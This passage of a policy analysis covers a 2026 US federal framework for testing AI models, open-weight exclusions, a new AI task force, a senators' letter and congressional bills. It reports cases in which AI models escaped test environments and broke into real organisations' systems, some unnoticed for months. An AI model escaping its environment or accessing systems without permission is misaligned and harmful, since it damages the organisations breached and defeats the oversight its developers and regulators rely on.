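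Developers of open-weight models have a different complaint. The framework leaves their models out, and explicitly provides that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release. Some people told Nolan that this favours companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Customers could form that preference even though the framework, as far as anyone knows, gives models no certificate. A salesperson can still mention that federal experts examined the product, and the customer can't find out which tests they ran or what counted as a pass.

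Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds, because developers can't recall weights once they are public. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told the industry on 4 August they were considering adding open-weight models. The reported wording protects open models only after release, so it would allow a review beforehand.

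The exclusion makes more sense as a decision about competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed AI companies dominating the market than of Chinese rivals (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who supports open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August briefing. No public evidence shows that the meeting affected the framework.

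Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American framework would do little about them. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. Restricting the use of Chinese models would require other measures, and officials have considered several, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to Biden, thought that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese companies an advantage. This would matter if reviews delayed American closed models by months, but a delay of about 30 days is small compared with the months by which Chinese models trailed American ones in CAISI's tests.

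### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton was new to intelligence work at this level, and his Senate confirmation hearing was only in July. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) noted that Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies days before the announcement.

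The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society, including consumer groups and religious organisations, which is a much broader job than testing models. It is unclear how the task force relates to the August framework. But Clayton's office oversees the intelligence agencies, including NSA, so he is well placed to settle disputes about the reviews. His appointment also moves AI policy further towards those agencies, which is unlikely to reassure people who want more of the testing done in public.

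Trump's announcement did not mention CISA, as Geller (2026) pointed out the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Four weeks later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result (*As the White House touts its AI task force*).

CISA may be involved without a public announcement, since it shares responsibility for section 3 and helps run Gold Eagle. But a water utility that wants to know how to prepare for a new model is much more likely to know someone at CISA than at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If the task force has to build those relationships itself, helping utilities prepare will take longer than it would through CISA.

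### The letter from Senators Cantwell and Rounds

On 13 October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. They were responding to cases in which AI models had escaped their test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. The senators cited revelations that hundreds of such incidents, and possibly tens of thousands, may have gone on for months without OpenAI's staff noticing.

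The senators want CAISI to have more resources and a broader mandate, and to lead work on measurable safety and security standards. The standards would cover the environments where companies train, test and use their own models, including protections against models accessing systems without permission. Like CAISI's agreements, the August framework may do little about models that only a developer's staff use, and the escapes that alarmed the senators happened before release.

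The senators also call for federal testing sites at CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories. Testers there would examine cyber, biological and chemical threats and check whether models evade their restrictions. The senators want universities, independent research organisations and qualified companies to be able to test models too.

Developers currently choose their outside testers. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in September that OpenAI had invited his group to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Non-disclosure agreements stopped METR's researchers from discussing some of what they found. Federal test sites could give researchers access without an invitation from the company if the government had the power to demand the model. A letter can't create that power, and it doesn't yet solve the problem of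 theft, which becomes more serious with each additional place that holds a copy of the weights.

### Bills on testing

Clayton and Kratsios can ignore the letter, so the proposals that could change the system most are in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill new in August, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

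NSA could still run the classified tests under civilian leadership. Its specialists know more about attacking computer systems than anyone at NIST, and some of the tests depend on secrets that only they hold. NSA would send the results to a civilian agency, which would make the decision, publish what it could and answer to the ordinary committees of Congress. A statute could also set the terms on which testers get a model, give developers a right of appeal and require public criteria for partners, all without revealing any test questions.

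Other proposals are less directly about testing. In June, lawmakers from both parties released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework for governing AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. That could make a testing requirement easier to pass, because companies might accept federal tests in exchange for temporary relief from some state rules. In late July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some lawmakers called for a government-held "kill switch", according to SiliconANGLE. The government would use that power after something had gone wrong, whereas a test before release might prevent the problem. H.R. 9333, the House bill, deals with a different stage, the reporting of flaws in AI systems.

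No bill requiring testing before release appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the current session ends in early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the Senate, and Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, which oversees NIST, would be in line to lead it. She could hold hearings on the framework and demand to see it. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
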